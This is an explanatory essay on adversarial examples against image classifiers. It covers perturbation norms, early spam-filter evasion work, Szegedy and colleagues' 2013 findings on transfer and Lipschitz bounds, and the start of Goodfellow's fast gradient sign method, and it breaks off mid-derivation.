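# Adversarial examples: how they were found, how gradient attacks produce them, and how worst-case differs from average-case sensitivity

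## Classifiers, gradients and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. Usually the input is a photograph, and the attacker changes some or all of its pixel values by a small amount. A person still sees the same photograph, but a model that labelled the original correctly now outputs a wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) include in their definition the requirement that the altered input resemble a valid one to a person. Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning (they mention one on SpamBayes, an email spam filter), but the subject in its present form dates from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs for deep image networks.

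"Slightly" calls for a measure of size, and "deliberately" for a method of finding the change. Both depend on what an image classifier computes.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) follows the common convention of scaling each pixel intensity to lie between 0 and 1. A greyscale image h pixels high and w pixels wide consists of hw numbers, and a colour image consists of 3hw, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An image made up of d numbers is a single point x in a space of d dimensions.

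Three collections of labelled images recur throughout the literature. MNIST contains handwritten digits in ten classes. The lecture slides *Attacking Neural Networks* list them as 28 by 28 greyscale images, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives the size as 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has three colour values, so d = 3,072. ImageNet is far larger. In papers on adversarial examples, the name usually means the subset described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), which contains photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with one correct label out of 1,000. The photographs vary in size, and networks commonly take a colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels, so d = 150,528.

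An image classifier is a function that takes these d numbers and returns K numbers, one for each class. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable parameters, the weights, written θ. The K raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (sum over all classes j of exp(zⱼ))

Softmax turns logits of (2, 1, 0), for example, into (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). People treat these values as probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that a class with a value of 0.67 is right two times in three. The predicted label is the class with the largest value, which is also the class with the largest logit because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

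The loss is a single number that measures how bad the output is for an image whose correct class is y. The standard choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. In the example it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Counting mistakes would be a more direct measure, but the count jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is uninformative. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) give this as the reason for using a smoother substitute. However, a perturbation can raise this smoother loss a good deal without changing the predicted label.

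A perturbation changes the label when it moves the input across a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. In lecture slides on adversarial attacks, Chan (2020) assigns an input to class i if the highest score among the other classes, minus the score of class i, is zero or less. The boundary is where this difference equals zero, and an attacker who wants a different label has to push it above zero.

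### Differentiating with respect to the input

Training searches for weights that make the loss small. In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) write this as minimising loss(θ, x, y) over the weights θ while the images x and labels y stay fixed. A program computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the training set.

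An attack keeps the weights θ fixed and changes the image. The attacker takes an input x and looks for a small perturbation r, a vector added to x, that makes loss(θ, x + r, y) large. To find it, the attacker uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values rather than the weights. Backpropagation computes both, so anyone who can train a network already has most of what an attack requires.

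Ordinary training minimises the average loss over unaltered images without accounting for an adversary, so Mądry and colleagues think it unsurprising that the resulting network is easy to attack. This seems right, but it explains only why training doesn't rule out adversarial examples, not why they are so easy to find.

The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of a scalar, such as the loss, with respect to each of the d input values. It has the same shape as the image. If its entry for one pixel value is 3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03.

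The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, with K rows and d columns. Each row is the input gradient of one class score, and each column describes how all the scores respond to one pixel value. Some authors use the logits as the outputs and others use the softmax probabilities, which gives different numbers for the same network. In 2018, Novak and colleagues measured average sensitivity with the Jacobian's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

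By the chain rule, the input gradient of the loss is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, multiplied by the Jacobian (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022, *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*). For cross-entropy and softmax, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit zᵢ is pᵢ − 1 if i is the correct class and pᵢ otherwise. With the probabilities (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and the first class correct, the three derivatives are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. The input gradient is the sum of the Jacobian's rows weighted by these derivatives. To first order, a small step along it lowers the correct class's logit relative to a weighted average of the others, in which the most probable of them has the largest weight. When the network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, all the weights are close to zero, and the loss gradient can be tiny even where the logits are quite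 sensitive to the input.

A full Jacobian also takes more computation than a gradient. Backpropagation yields the gradient of one scalar in a single backward pass, whereas the Jacobian ordinarily takes one pass per class. The Jacobian has 7,840 entries for an MNIST network and about 150 million for an ImageNet network. Sheatsley and colleagues complain that researchers have largely overlooked this extra computation when comparing attacks.

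### Measuring the perturbation

Three measures of the size of r dominate the field.

- L0 is the number of entries of r that differ from zero.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- L-infinity is the largest absolute value among its entries.

The vector (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) has an L0 size of 3, an L2 size of about 0.17 and an L-infinity size of 0.1. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) notes that L0 isn't a norm in the mathematical sense. Doubling a vector has to double its norm, but doubling the entries of r doesn't change how many are nonzero. L0 is still commonly called a norm. Authors also differ in how they count changes to colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, while others count each value separately.

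The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure it. On a scale from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 lets every pixel value change by up to a tenth of the full range, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An L2 budget of 0.1 is far tighter, because changing every value by 0.1 produces a perturbation whose L2 length is 0.1 times the square root of d, or 2.8 on MNIST, 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore recommend scaling L2 budgets with the square root of d, so that a budget allows roughly the same change per pixel at any image size.

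None of these numbers measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Sliding a photograph one pixel to the left can change thousands of values by large amounts, yet hardly anybody would see it. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best. Sheatsley and colleagues report a growing dispute over whether the norms are meaningful, even for images. Researchers still use the norms because they are exact and easy to compute.

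### The most damaging direction

Take any smooth function f of the input, and let g be its input gradient at x. For a small perturbation r,

f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + g · r

where g · r is the sum of the products of matching entries, g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ and so on. The approximation becomes exact as r shrinks to zero, and for larger r it can fail badly. Many image networks are a special case. If their only nonlinearity is the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, then the logits are piecewise linear in the input, as Mądry and colleagues observe. The formula then holds exactly for the logits until r carries the input across into a neighbouring piece.

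Finding the most damaging small perturbation now means making g · r as large as possible within the size limit, and the answer depends on the norm used to measure size. Suppose there are only three inputs, with g = (3, −1, 0.5).

Under an L-infinity budget of 0.1, each entry of r can move by up to 0.1 regardless of the others. f increases most when every entry moves the full distance, up where g is positive and down where it is negative. That gives r = 0.1 × (1, −1, 1), which increases f by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45. The third input affects f only one-sixth as much as the first, but it moves just as far because moving it doesn't limit how far the others can move.

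Under an L2 limit, making one entry of r larger leaves less room for the others. The product g · r equals the length of g times the length of r times the cosine of the angle between them, so for a fixed length of r it is largest when r points in the same direction as g. The length of g is the square root of 10.25, about 3.2, so a step of length 0.1 in that direction changes f by about 0.32.

If the attacker may change only one entry, and by at most 0.1, they should choose the first, and the resulting change is 0.3. An L0 budget alone would not limit how much that entry changes, so the attacker could move a pixel value all the way to 0 or 1, far enough to make the linear approximation doubtful.

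| Limit on r | Best r | Change in f |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity size at most 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.45 |
| L2 size at most 0.1 | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) | 0.32 |
| One entry, by at most 0.1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.30 |

The order of the results in the last column follows from the limits themselves, because every vector of L2 length 0.1 or less also satisfies the L-infinity limit, and a change of 0.1 to a single entry satisfies both. The column therefore doesn't rank the norms by how dangerous they are. If the L2 budget is raised to 0.17, the length of the sign vector in the first row, the L2 result rises to 0.55.

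The differences matter near a decision boundary. Let f be the score of a rival class minus the score of the correct class, and suppose f is −0.4. The L-infinity perturbation raises f to 0.05, so the label changes. The L2 perturbation in the table raises f only to −0.08, so the image keeps its correct label.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to first order, the largest possible change is ε times the dual norm of the gradient g, where the dual norm is the one that pairs with the norm limiting r. For an L-infinity budget, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, and for an L2 budget it is the L2 length of g. The sum has one term for every input, which is why the number of inputs matters so much in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 account of linear models.

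Worst-case sensitivity is the largest output change that a perturbation within the budget can cause, and average-case sensitivity is the typical output change under a random perturbation of a given size. Each entry of the worst-case perturbation has the same sign as the corresponding entry of g, so their products all add up, whereas with random signs many of the products cancel.

### What the attacker wants and knows

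Chan distinguishes two ways to formulate an attack. A maximum-loss attack sets a limit on the size of the perturbation r and tries to maximize the loss within that limit, whether or not the label changes. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so the size of r is a result of the calculation.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack seeks a particular one. The untargeted attacker increases the loss for the correct label, and the targeted attacker decreases the loss for the chosen label. Reaching a chosen class is harder, and an attacker who can reach every class can also solve the untargeted problem by trying each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. This takes nine attempts on MNIST and 999 on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner use "average case" for a target class picked at random and "worst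 case" for the class that is hardest to reach. These terms are unrelated to average-case and worst-case sensitivity.

A white-box attack uses the model's weights, and so its gradients. Carlini and Wagner defend the assumption that an attacker has this access by citing earlier work in which an attacker without the weights trained a substitute model, attacked it, and used the resulting images against the original. This method relies on transfer, which means that adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool another.

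## The first finding: Szegedy and colleagues, 2013

### Getting past filters

Spammers altered inputs to fool trained classifiers long before anyone did the same to photographs. Email filters learned which words were typical of spam, so spammers added innocent words and broke up the suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this contest as a mathematical game. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each feature of an email a number for how strongly it points to spam, adds the numbers up and blocks the email if the total passes a threshold. The spammer knows all the numbers and looks for the set of changes that brings the email's total under the threshold and weakens its sales message least.

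This is already a minimum-distance attack, though it measures distance with a cost where later work uses a norm. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the numbers to make a step-by-step search practical. They also worked out how a filter should respond to a spammer who attacks this way.

Lowd and Meek pointed out in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) that a real spammer rarely knows the filter's weights. Their attacker can only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. They trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, a successful disguise took a median of 23 word changes and about 261,000 queries against naive Bayes,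 and 10 changes and 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. With only the 1,000 most common words, the attacker needed slightly more changes but less than a tenth of the queries. These medians exclude the runs in which the attacker couldn't find even one feature that mattered, which were 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. A reader would notice 10 or 23 altered words, but nobody in this literature required the changes to be invisible, as long as the email still worked as spam.

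Earlier attacks of this kind worked on linear classifiers and a limited class of others. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, extended them to any classifier with a differentiable score, including neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible). They mainly applied the attack to detectors of malicious PDF files. The classifier gives each file x a score g(x), which is negative for files it accepts as legitimate. The attacker starts from a malicious file and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest. If a step lands more than a fixed distance from the original file, the attacker projects the result back to that distance.

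Biggio and colleagues chose this maximum-loss attack because a defender can stop a sample that barely crosses the decision boundary by shifting the threshold a little. They noticed that following the gradient can lead into regions with no training data, where g may be flat and its value means little. To counter this, they added a mimicry term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate samples. For an attacker who doesn't have the model, they proposed training a surrogate classifier on similar data, labelled by the target where possible, and attacking the surrogate.

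*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarizes their experiments, in which the attack made a support vector machine classify a handwritten 3 as a 7, although people still plainly saw a 3. Neural networks were fairly robust to the plain attack, but not to an attacker who had full knowledge and used mimicry.

### Who was first

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which went online on 21 December 2013, gave adversarial examples their name. In an interview published as Scale AI's *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy says that he found the examples in 2011 but did not publish them for more than a year because he was too lazy. He and his manager had planned a paper about "blind spots" in neural networks. Then Wojciech Zaremba suggested a joint paper that would collect curious properties of networks, and as other contributors dropped out, adversarial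 examples came to fill most of it. The other property that stayed in the paper was that single units in a network's upper layers were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. His earliest written record of Szegedy's work is a 2012 email from Yoshua Bengio. *What are adversarial examples?*, Chadha's notes (2020) on a lecture by Goodfellow, gives a second-hand account of what Szegedy was trying to do. According to the notes, he was trying to understand a convolutional network by gradually changing a picture of one object until the network classified it as another, and the classification changed when the picture had hardly changed.

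Szegedy and colleagues were the first to show that the change that fools a network could be imperceptible, and they did so on the best networks then available for recognising photographs. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, credits them with being the first to discover the phenomenon as well as to name it, which is too generous. Goodfellow describes the gradient attacks as concurrent work but notes that Biggio and colleagues published earlier in 2013. By publication date, then, Biggio and colleagues were the first to fool neural networks by following a gradient. Nine years before that, Dalvi and colleagues had posed the problem of evading a classifier at the lowest cost to the attacker.

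It is less clear who first observed transfer. Goodfellow credits the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, but Biggio and colleagues were already relying on transfer when they attacked through a surrogate, since such an attack works only if inputs that evade one classifier also evade another. Szegedy and colleagues added a measurement of transfer between networks that had not been trained to imitate each other.

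The timing also explains some of the attention the finding received. According to Goodfellow, a mistake by an image classifier wasn't interesting before about 2013, because classifiers usually made mistakes.

### The closest image with another label

Let f(x) be the label that a network gives to image x, and let l be some other label that the attacker picks. Szegedy and colleagues look for the perturbation r that solves the following problem:

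minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every entry of x + r lying between 0 and 1

The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for L2 length. The solution gives the valid image closest to x that the network labels l, so this is a targeted, minimum-distance attack. The limits on the entries (the "box") exist because a pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white.

The condition f(x + r) = l is difficult to handle. A label, like a count of mistakes, has no useful derivative, so it gives an optimiser no direction to follow until it reaches the region labelled l. That region can also have a complicated shape, so a search may stop at a point that is closer to x than its neighbours but not the closest overall.

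The authors therefore replace the condition with a penalty and solve an easier problem:

minimise c‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, l), subject to every entry of x + r lying between 0 and 1

The loss is small when the network confidently assigns the chosen label l, and it changes smoothly with r. The positive number c sets the weight of the penalty on distortion.

A toy case with a single pixel shows what c does. Suppose the pixel starts at 0.2, and the logit of the chosen class minus the logit of the original class is −2 + 4r. The label changes when r passes 0.5. The cross-entropy loss for the chosen class is log(1 + exp(2 − 4r)), and a little calculus gives the best r for each price:

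| c | Best r | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | unchanged |
| 2 | 0.50 | on the boundary |
| 1 | 0.77 | changed, with more distortion than necessary |

If c is too high, the optimiser prefers to leave the image nearly alone. If c is too low, it pays for confidence that the attacker doesn't need. The value to look for is the largest c at which the label still changes, here just under 2, and a line search finds it by trying a series of values. (The paper itself speaks of finding the minimum c, which doesn't fit the formula as printed. Carlini and Wagner, who restate the method with the squared length, describe the search more clearly, as one for the c that gives the adversarial example at the smallest distance.)

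For each c, Szegedy and colleagues minimise with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that predates deep learning. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Newton's method also uses the curvature, but for an ImageNet photograph the matrix of second derivatives would have about 23 billion entries. L-BFGS estimates the curvature from its last few steps and the gradients there, without storing that matrix. The box-constrained version also keeps every pixel in range.

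This procedure would find the exact solution if the loss were convex. Neural networks aren't convex, so it finds an approximation. The true closest adversarial image is at least as near to the original as the one the search found, so the distortions below are upper limits on what an attacker needs.

### Ostriches and digits

The best-known result is for AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers of weights that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and altered them so that it labelled them "ostrich, Struthio camelus". They chose the examples at random and say they did not select among them afterwards. They also altered images of cars so that a car detector no longer recognised them. The detector was built on features that another network had learned from about ten million YouTube images.

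Szegedy and colleagues measure distortion as the square root of the average squared change in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying this distortion by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the L2 length of the change. For AlexNet, the mean distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

Szegedy and colleagues attacked six models trained on MNIST. Three were linear classifiers with no hidden layers, which differed in λ, the strength of the weight decay penalty that keeps weights small during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers. The last was a softmax classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its own input.

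| Model | Test error on unaltered images | Average distortion | Average L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

The distortion column gives the average change that brought a model's accuracy on the training images to 0%. The search continues until the label changes, so the useful comparison is the size of the change each model required, not the 0% itself. The linear model with the heaviest weight decay is the hardest to fool, but it also misclassifies one unaltered digit in five. The two networks with hidden layers make far fewer mistakes on unseen, unaltered digits than the weakly regularised linear model, but they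 are about as easy to fool.

The MNIST changes are less subtle than those in the ostrich examples. A distortion of 0.06 is about 15 brightness steps. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) limit the claim that people can't see the difference to "some datasets, such as ImageNet". Much of this contrast comes from image size. Assuming the usual 224 by 224 crop, a distortion of 0.0065 per value on AlexNet adds up to an L2 length of about 2.5, somewhat longer than the MNIST perturbations for the networks with hidden layers. But the AlexNet perturbation is spread over nearly 200 times as many values, so each value changes less.

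For comparison, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, so the typical random change was as large as the whole range from black to white. People can hardly read the results, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. The adversarial digits had distortions of about 0.06, roughly a sixteenth as large, and the models they were made for got none of them right. The direction of a perturbation must therefore matter a great deal, since its size can't explain this difference.

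### Testing one network's adversarial examples on another

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each network has its own weak spots, arising by accident from its random starting weights or its particular training images. If so, an image made to fool one network should not fool another. They fed the adversarial images made for each of the six MNIST models to the other five.

Their results form a table in which each row is the model the images were made for, each column is the model that classifies them, and each cell gives the error rate. The diagonal is 100% by construction. The other cells are easy to misread for two reasons. First, a model already misclassifies some unaltered images, and only errors above that rate count as transfer. For example, the most heavily regularised linear model misclassifies about 21% to 25% of the images made for either network with hidden layers or for the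 autoencoder, but it also misclassifies 21.2% of the unaltered training images. Second, distortion varies from row to row. Images made for that same linear model fool the two networks with hidden layers 48.1% and 47% of the time, the highest rates for those networks off the diagonal, but they have more than twice the distortion of the images made for either network.

There is still a real effect after these allowances. Images made for the 200-unit network, at a distortion of 0.065, raise the error of the 100-unit network to 20.3%, while Gaussian noise with a larger standard deviation of 0.1 causes that network no errors. The effect is weaker in the other direction, where images made for the 100-unit network give the 200-unit network an error rate of only 6.6%.

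All six models had trained on the same images, which might explain the overlap. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two disjoint halves. Network A, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and network B, with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units, trained on one half. Network C had the same design as A and trained on the other half. All three had test errors of 2% to 2.1% on unaltered digits. This time the researchers altered test images, which none of the networks had trained on.

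| Change to the test images | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made to fool A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made to fool B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made to fool C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made to fool A, amplified | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made to fool B, amplified | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
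| Made to fool C, amplified | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

In the upper half of the table, few adversarial images transfer between networks trained on different halves of the data. C misclassifies 5.9% of the images made to fool A, compared with 2.4% of images with noise of about the same size. From these results alone, one could reasonably conclude that the weak spots are mostly specific to each network.

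For the amplified rows, Szegedy and colleagues kept the direction of each perturbation and lengthened it to a distortion of 0.1. C's error on images made for A rises to 43%, while noise of equal size leaves it at 2.7%. The likely reason is that a minimum-distance attack puts the image just across A's boundary, and C's boundary may lie a little further on. Biggio and colleagues gave the same reason for not stopping at the boundary. I think the amplified rows are therefore the better measure of what the networks share. They also suggest that the training data matters more than the design. Images made for A or B produce an error of at least 96% in the other network, even though the two differ in design. The corresponding errors for A and C, which differ only in data and random start, are 43% and 27%.

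The experiment is limited evidence for a general claim, because it used only one network of each kind, all small and fully connected, and the two halves of MNIST are different samples of the same sort of handwriting. It does rule out the possibility that adversarial examples merely reflect one network's overfitting to its own training images. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues examined why networks might share these directions.

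Szegedy and colleagues also added adversarial examples to the training data. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on those. They measured these error rates on ordinary digits, so the rates don't measure whether the network had become harder to attack.

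### What "discontinuous" can mean

Szegedy and colleagues describe the mapping that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous", which is wrong if taken literally. Each layer of these networks is a continuous function, and a chain of continuous functions is continuous, so the logits can't jump. The label does jump at a decision boundary, but that is true of every classifier that uses more than one label.

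Continuity, however, guarantees only that for any tolerance there is some distance the input can move while the output stays within that tolerance. That distance can be tiny, so a continuous function can still change greatly between inputs too close for anyone to tell apart. Shalizi (2014) describes this better in his notes on the paper for a Carnegie Mellon reading group, where he says the classifier isn't "perceptually continuous", meaning that inputs that look the same to a person can get very different outputs.

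The exact way to talk about steepness is the Lipschitz constant. A function φ has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

holds for every input x and every perturbation r. It is the greatest factor by which the function can stretch a difference between two inputs. If one function feeds into another, the stretching factors multiply at worst, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound for the whole network.

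A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant and applies the ReLU can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most W's largest singular value. Adding a constant doesn't change the difference, and the ReLU can shrink it but not enlarge it, as can max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. Szegedy and colleagues computed this bound for AlexNet's weight layers and got 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The product of these bounds is 792,792, not counting the normalisation layers, which need a factor of their own.

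A large upper bound doesn't prove that a network is highly sensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose one layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, the next layer does the reverse, and neither has a ReLU. Each layer has a stretching factor of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they return every input unchanged and the true factor is 1. A network can reach its bound only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out along the direction the next layer stretches most. The bound is calculated without checking whether this happens.

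A small bound would guarantee that small perturbations can't change the label. If the outputs can move by at most L‖r‖, the gap between two logits can shrink by at most √2 L‖r‖. Suppose the top logit leads the next by 3. With L = 1, no perturbation with an L2 length below about 2.1 can change the label. With L = 792,792, the guarantee covers only lengths below about 0.000003, while the ostrich perturbations have a length of around 2.5. Szegedy and colleagues make the same distinction between large and small bounds and propose penalising the bounds during training.

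Shalizi wasn't persuaded that the bounds explain adversarial examples, because the Lipschitz constant is a global property and not a local one. I agree with him. The constant is the function's maximum steepness anywhere in the input space, including regions that contain only static, whereas an adversarial example depends on how steep the function is near one particular photograph. Szegedy and colleagues themselves say that the bounds don't explain why the examples carry over between networks.

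### Rare but everywhere

The networks do well on test images they have never seen, yet the attack succeeded on every image Szegedy and colleagues tried. These results seem contradictory, because if every image has misclassified images so close to it, we would expect the networks to get ordinary test images wrong more often.

Szegedy and colleagues end by guessing that the set of adversarial inputs has extremely low probability but is dense, much like the rational numbers. There is a rational number as close as you like to any point on the number line, but the rationals take up no length, so a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being rational. In the same way, adversarial inputs could lie next to virtually every image and still almost never turn up in a test set. Elsewhere they call these inputs "pockets" that an optimiser can find but random sampling around an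 image is unlikely to hit.

The analogy can't be exact, because the network's outputs vary continuously with the image. If the correct class leads by a clear margin at some image, it also leads throughout a small ball around that image, so the ball contains no errors. A dense set would have points in every ball. Likewise, if a wrong class clearly leads at an adversarial image, it leads throughout a small ball around it, and that ball has volume, unlike the rationals. The guess can mean at most that small regions of error lie a short but nonzero distance from nearly every image.

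Part of the paper's evidence fits the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, rare pockets. Moderate random noise almost never caused errors in the networks with hidden layers, so errors must be rare among random neighbours of an image. The amplified perturbations fit less well. If the pockets were tiny, pushing an image two-thirds further in the same direction should often carry it out the other side, but the attacked network's error stayed at 100%. The linear models fit worst, because they had adversarial examples too, even though the region a linear classifier assigns to a class is convex and has no pockets. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy based their rival explanation on linearity a year later. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues offered the pocket idea tentatively and said they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

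Shalizi's notes contain two other suggestions from the same period, neither of which requires the errors to be scattered like the rational numbers. Shalizi himself suggested that a network learns to do well on a finite set of images with large gaps around each one, and that this task doesn't require it to behave smoothly inside the gaps. David Choi, an audience member, wondered whether the effect might be a general feature of very high dimensions, where most of a body's volume lies close to its surface and most points may therefore be close to some boundary.

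### Later standing

In 2024, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* was runner-up for the first Test of Time award from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference (ICLR, 2024, *ICLR 2024 Test of Time Award*). The chairs considered papers from the 2013 and 2014 meetings and gave the award to Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. They chose *Intriguing properties* as runner-up because it had helped start research on both attacks and defences.

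The method became outdated sooner than the findings. L-BFGS needs many gradient computations for each value of c, and the line search over c has to be repeated for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy say this amount of computation made training on adversarial examples impractical at the time, because the network needs new examples throughout training.

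## One step along the sign of the gradient: Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014

Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered through the space of images. A network would have to be highly nonlinear to produce such pockets. A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy argued instead in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. They used this idea to derive an attack that needs only one gradient per image, which made it fast enough to use during training.

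### Small changes that add up

The argument starts from the limited precision of ordinary image files, which store 256 levels of brightness and lose any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. If two photographs differ by less than that in every pixel value, a classifier should give them the same label.

Now take a linear classifier that computes the score w · x, where w is a vector of weights, one for each pixel value. Adding a perturbation r changes the score by w · r. Under an L-infinity budget ε, the largest possible increase comes from

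r = ε sign(w)

where sign(w) replaces each positive weight with 1 and each negative weight with −1. (The paper prints this without the ε, which must be a slip, because its next formula includes it.) If the weights have an average magnitude of m and there are d of them, the score rises by εmd. The change to each pixel stays within ε however large the image is, but the change in the score grows in proportion to d.

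Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. On an MNIST digit, with d = 784 and ε = 0.25, each pixel adds 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 to the score, and together they add 1.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0025 × √784 = 0.07.

| Image | ε | Shift with aligned signs | Typical shift with random signs | Ratio |
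|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, d = 784 | 0.25 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 28 |
| ImageNet crop, d = 150,528 | 0.25 | 376 | 0.97 | 388 |
| ImageNet crop, d = 150,528 | 0.007 | 10.5 | 0.027 | 388 |

For this linear score, worst-case sensitivity is the square root of d times average-case sensitivity, whatever the budget. Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, so a person would find them about equally faint, but the worst-case one moves the score 28 or 388 times as far as the random one typically does.

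The ratio is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by their L2 length. It reaches its maximum, the square root of d, only when all the weights have equal magnitude. If a single pixel carried all the weight, the ratio would be 1, and random signs would shift the score by as much as chosen ones. The table also omits the correct class's initial lead. A shift of 1.96 changes the label if that lead was 1 but not if it was 5.

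Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy compare the effect to accidental steganography, where steganography means hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The perturbation is much fainter than the picture but lines up far better with the model's weights.

### The fast gradient sign method

For a network, the input gradient of the loss, g, takes the place of w, since a small perturbation r raises the loss by about g · r. The best step within the budget is then the fast gradient sign method, often shortened to FGSM:

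r = ε sign(g)

To carry out the attack, a program computes the gradient of the loss for the correct label, keeps only the signs of its entries, multiplies them by ε and adds the result to the image.

This untargeted maximum-loss attack stops after one gradient. It moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, including pixels that hardly affect the loss, and does not check whether a smaller change would have been enough. Keeping only the signs helps when a very confident network has a tiny loss gradient, because multiplying a gradient by a small positive number doesn't change its signs. Tiny gradients make the attack fail only if the computer rounds the entries to zero.

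For logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes, the method involves no approximation. Write the two labels as y = 1 and y = −1. The loss is

log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + b)))

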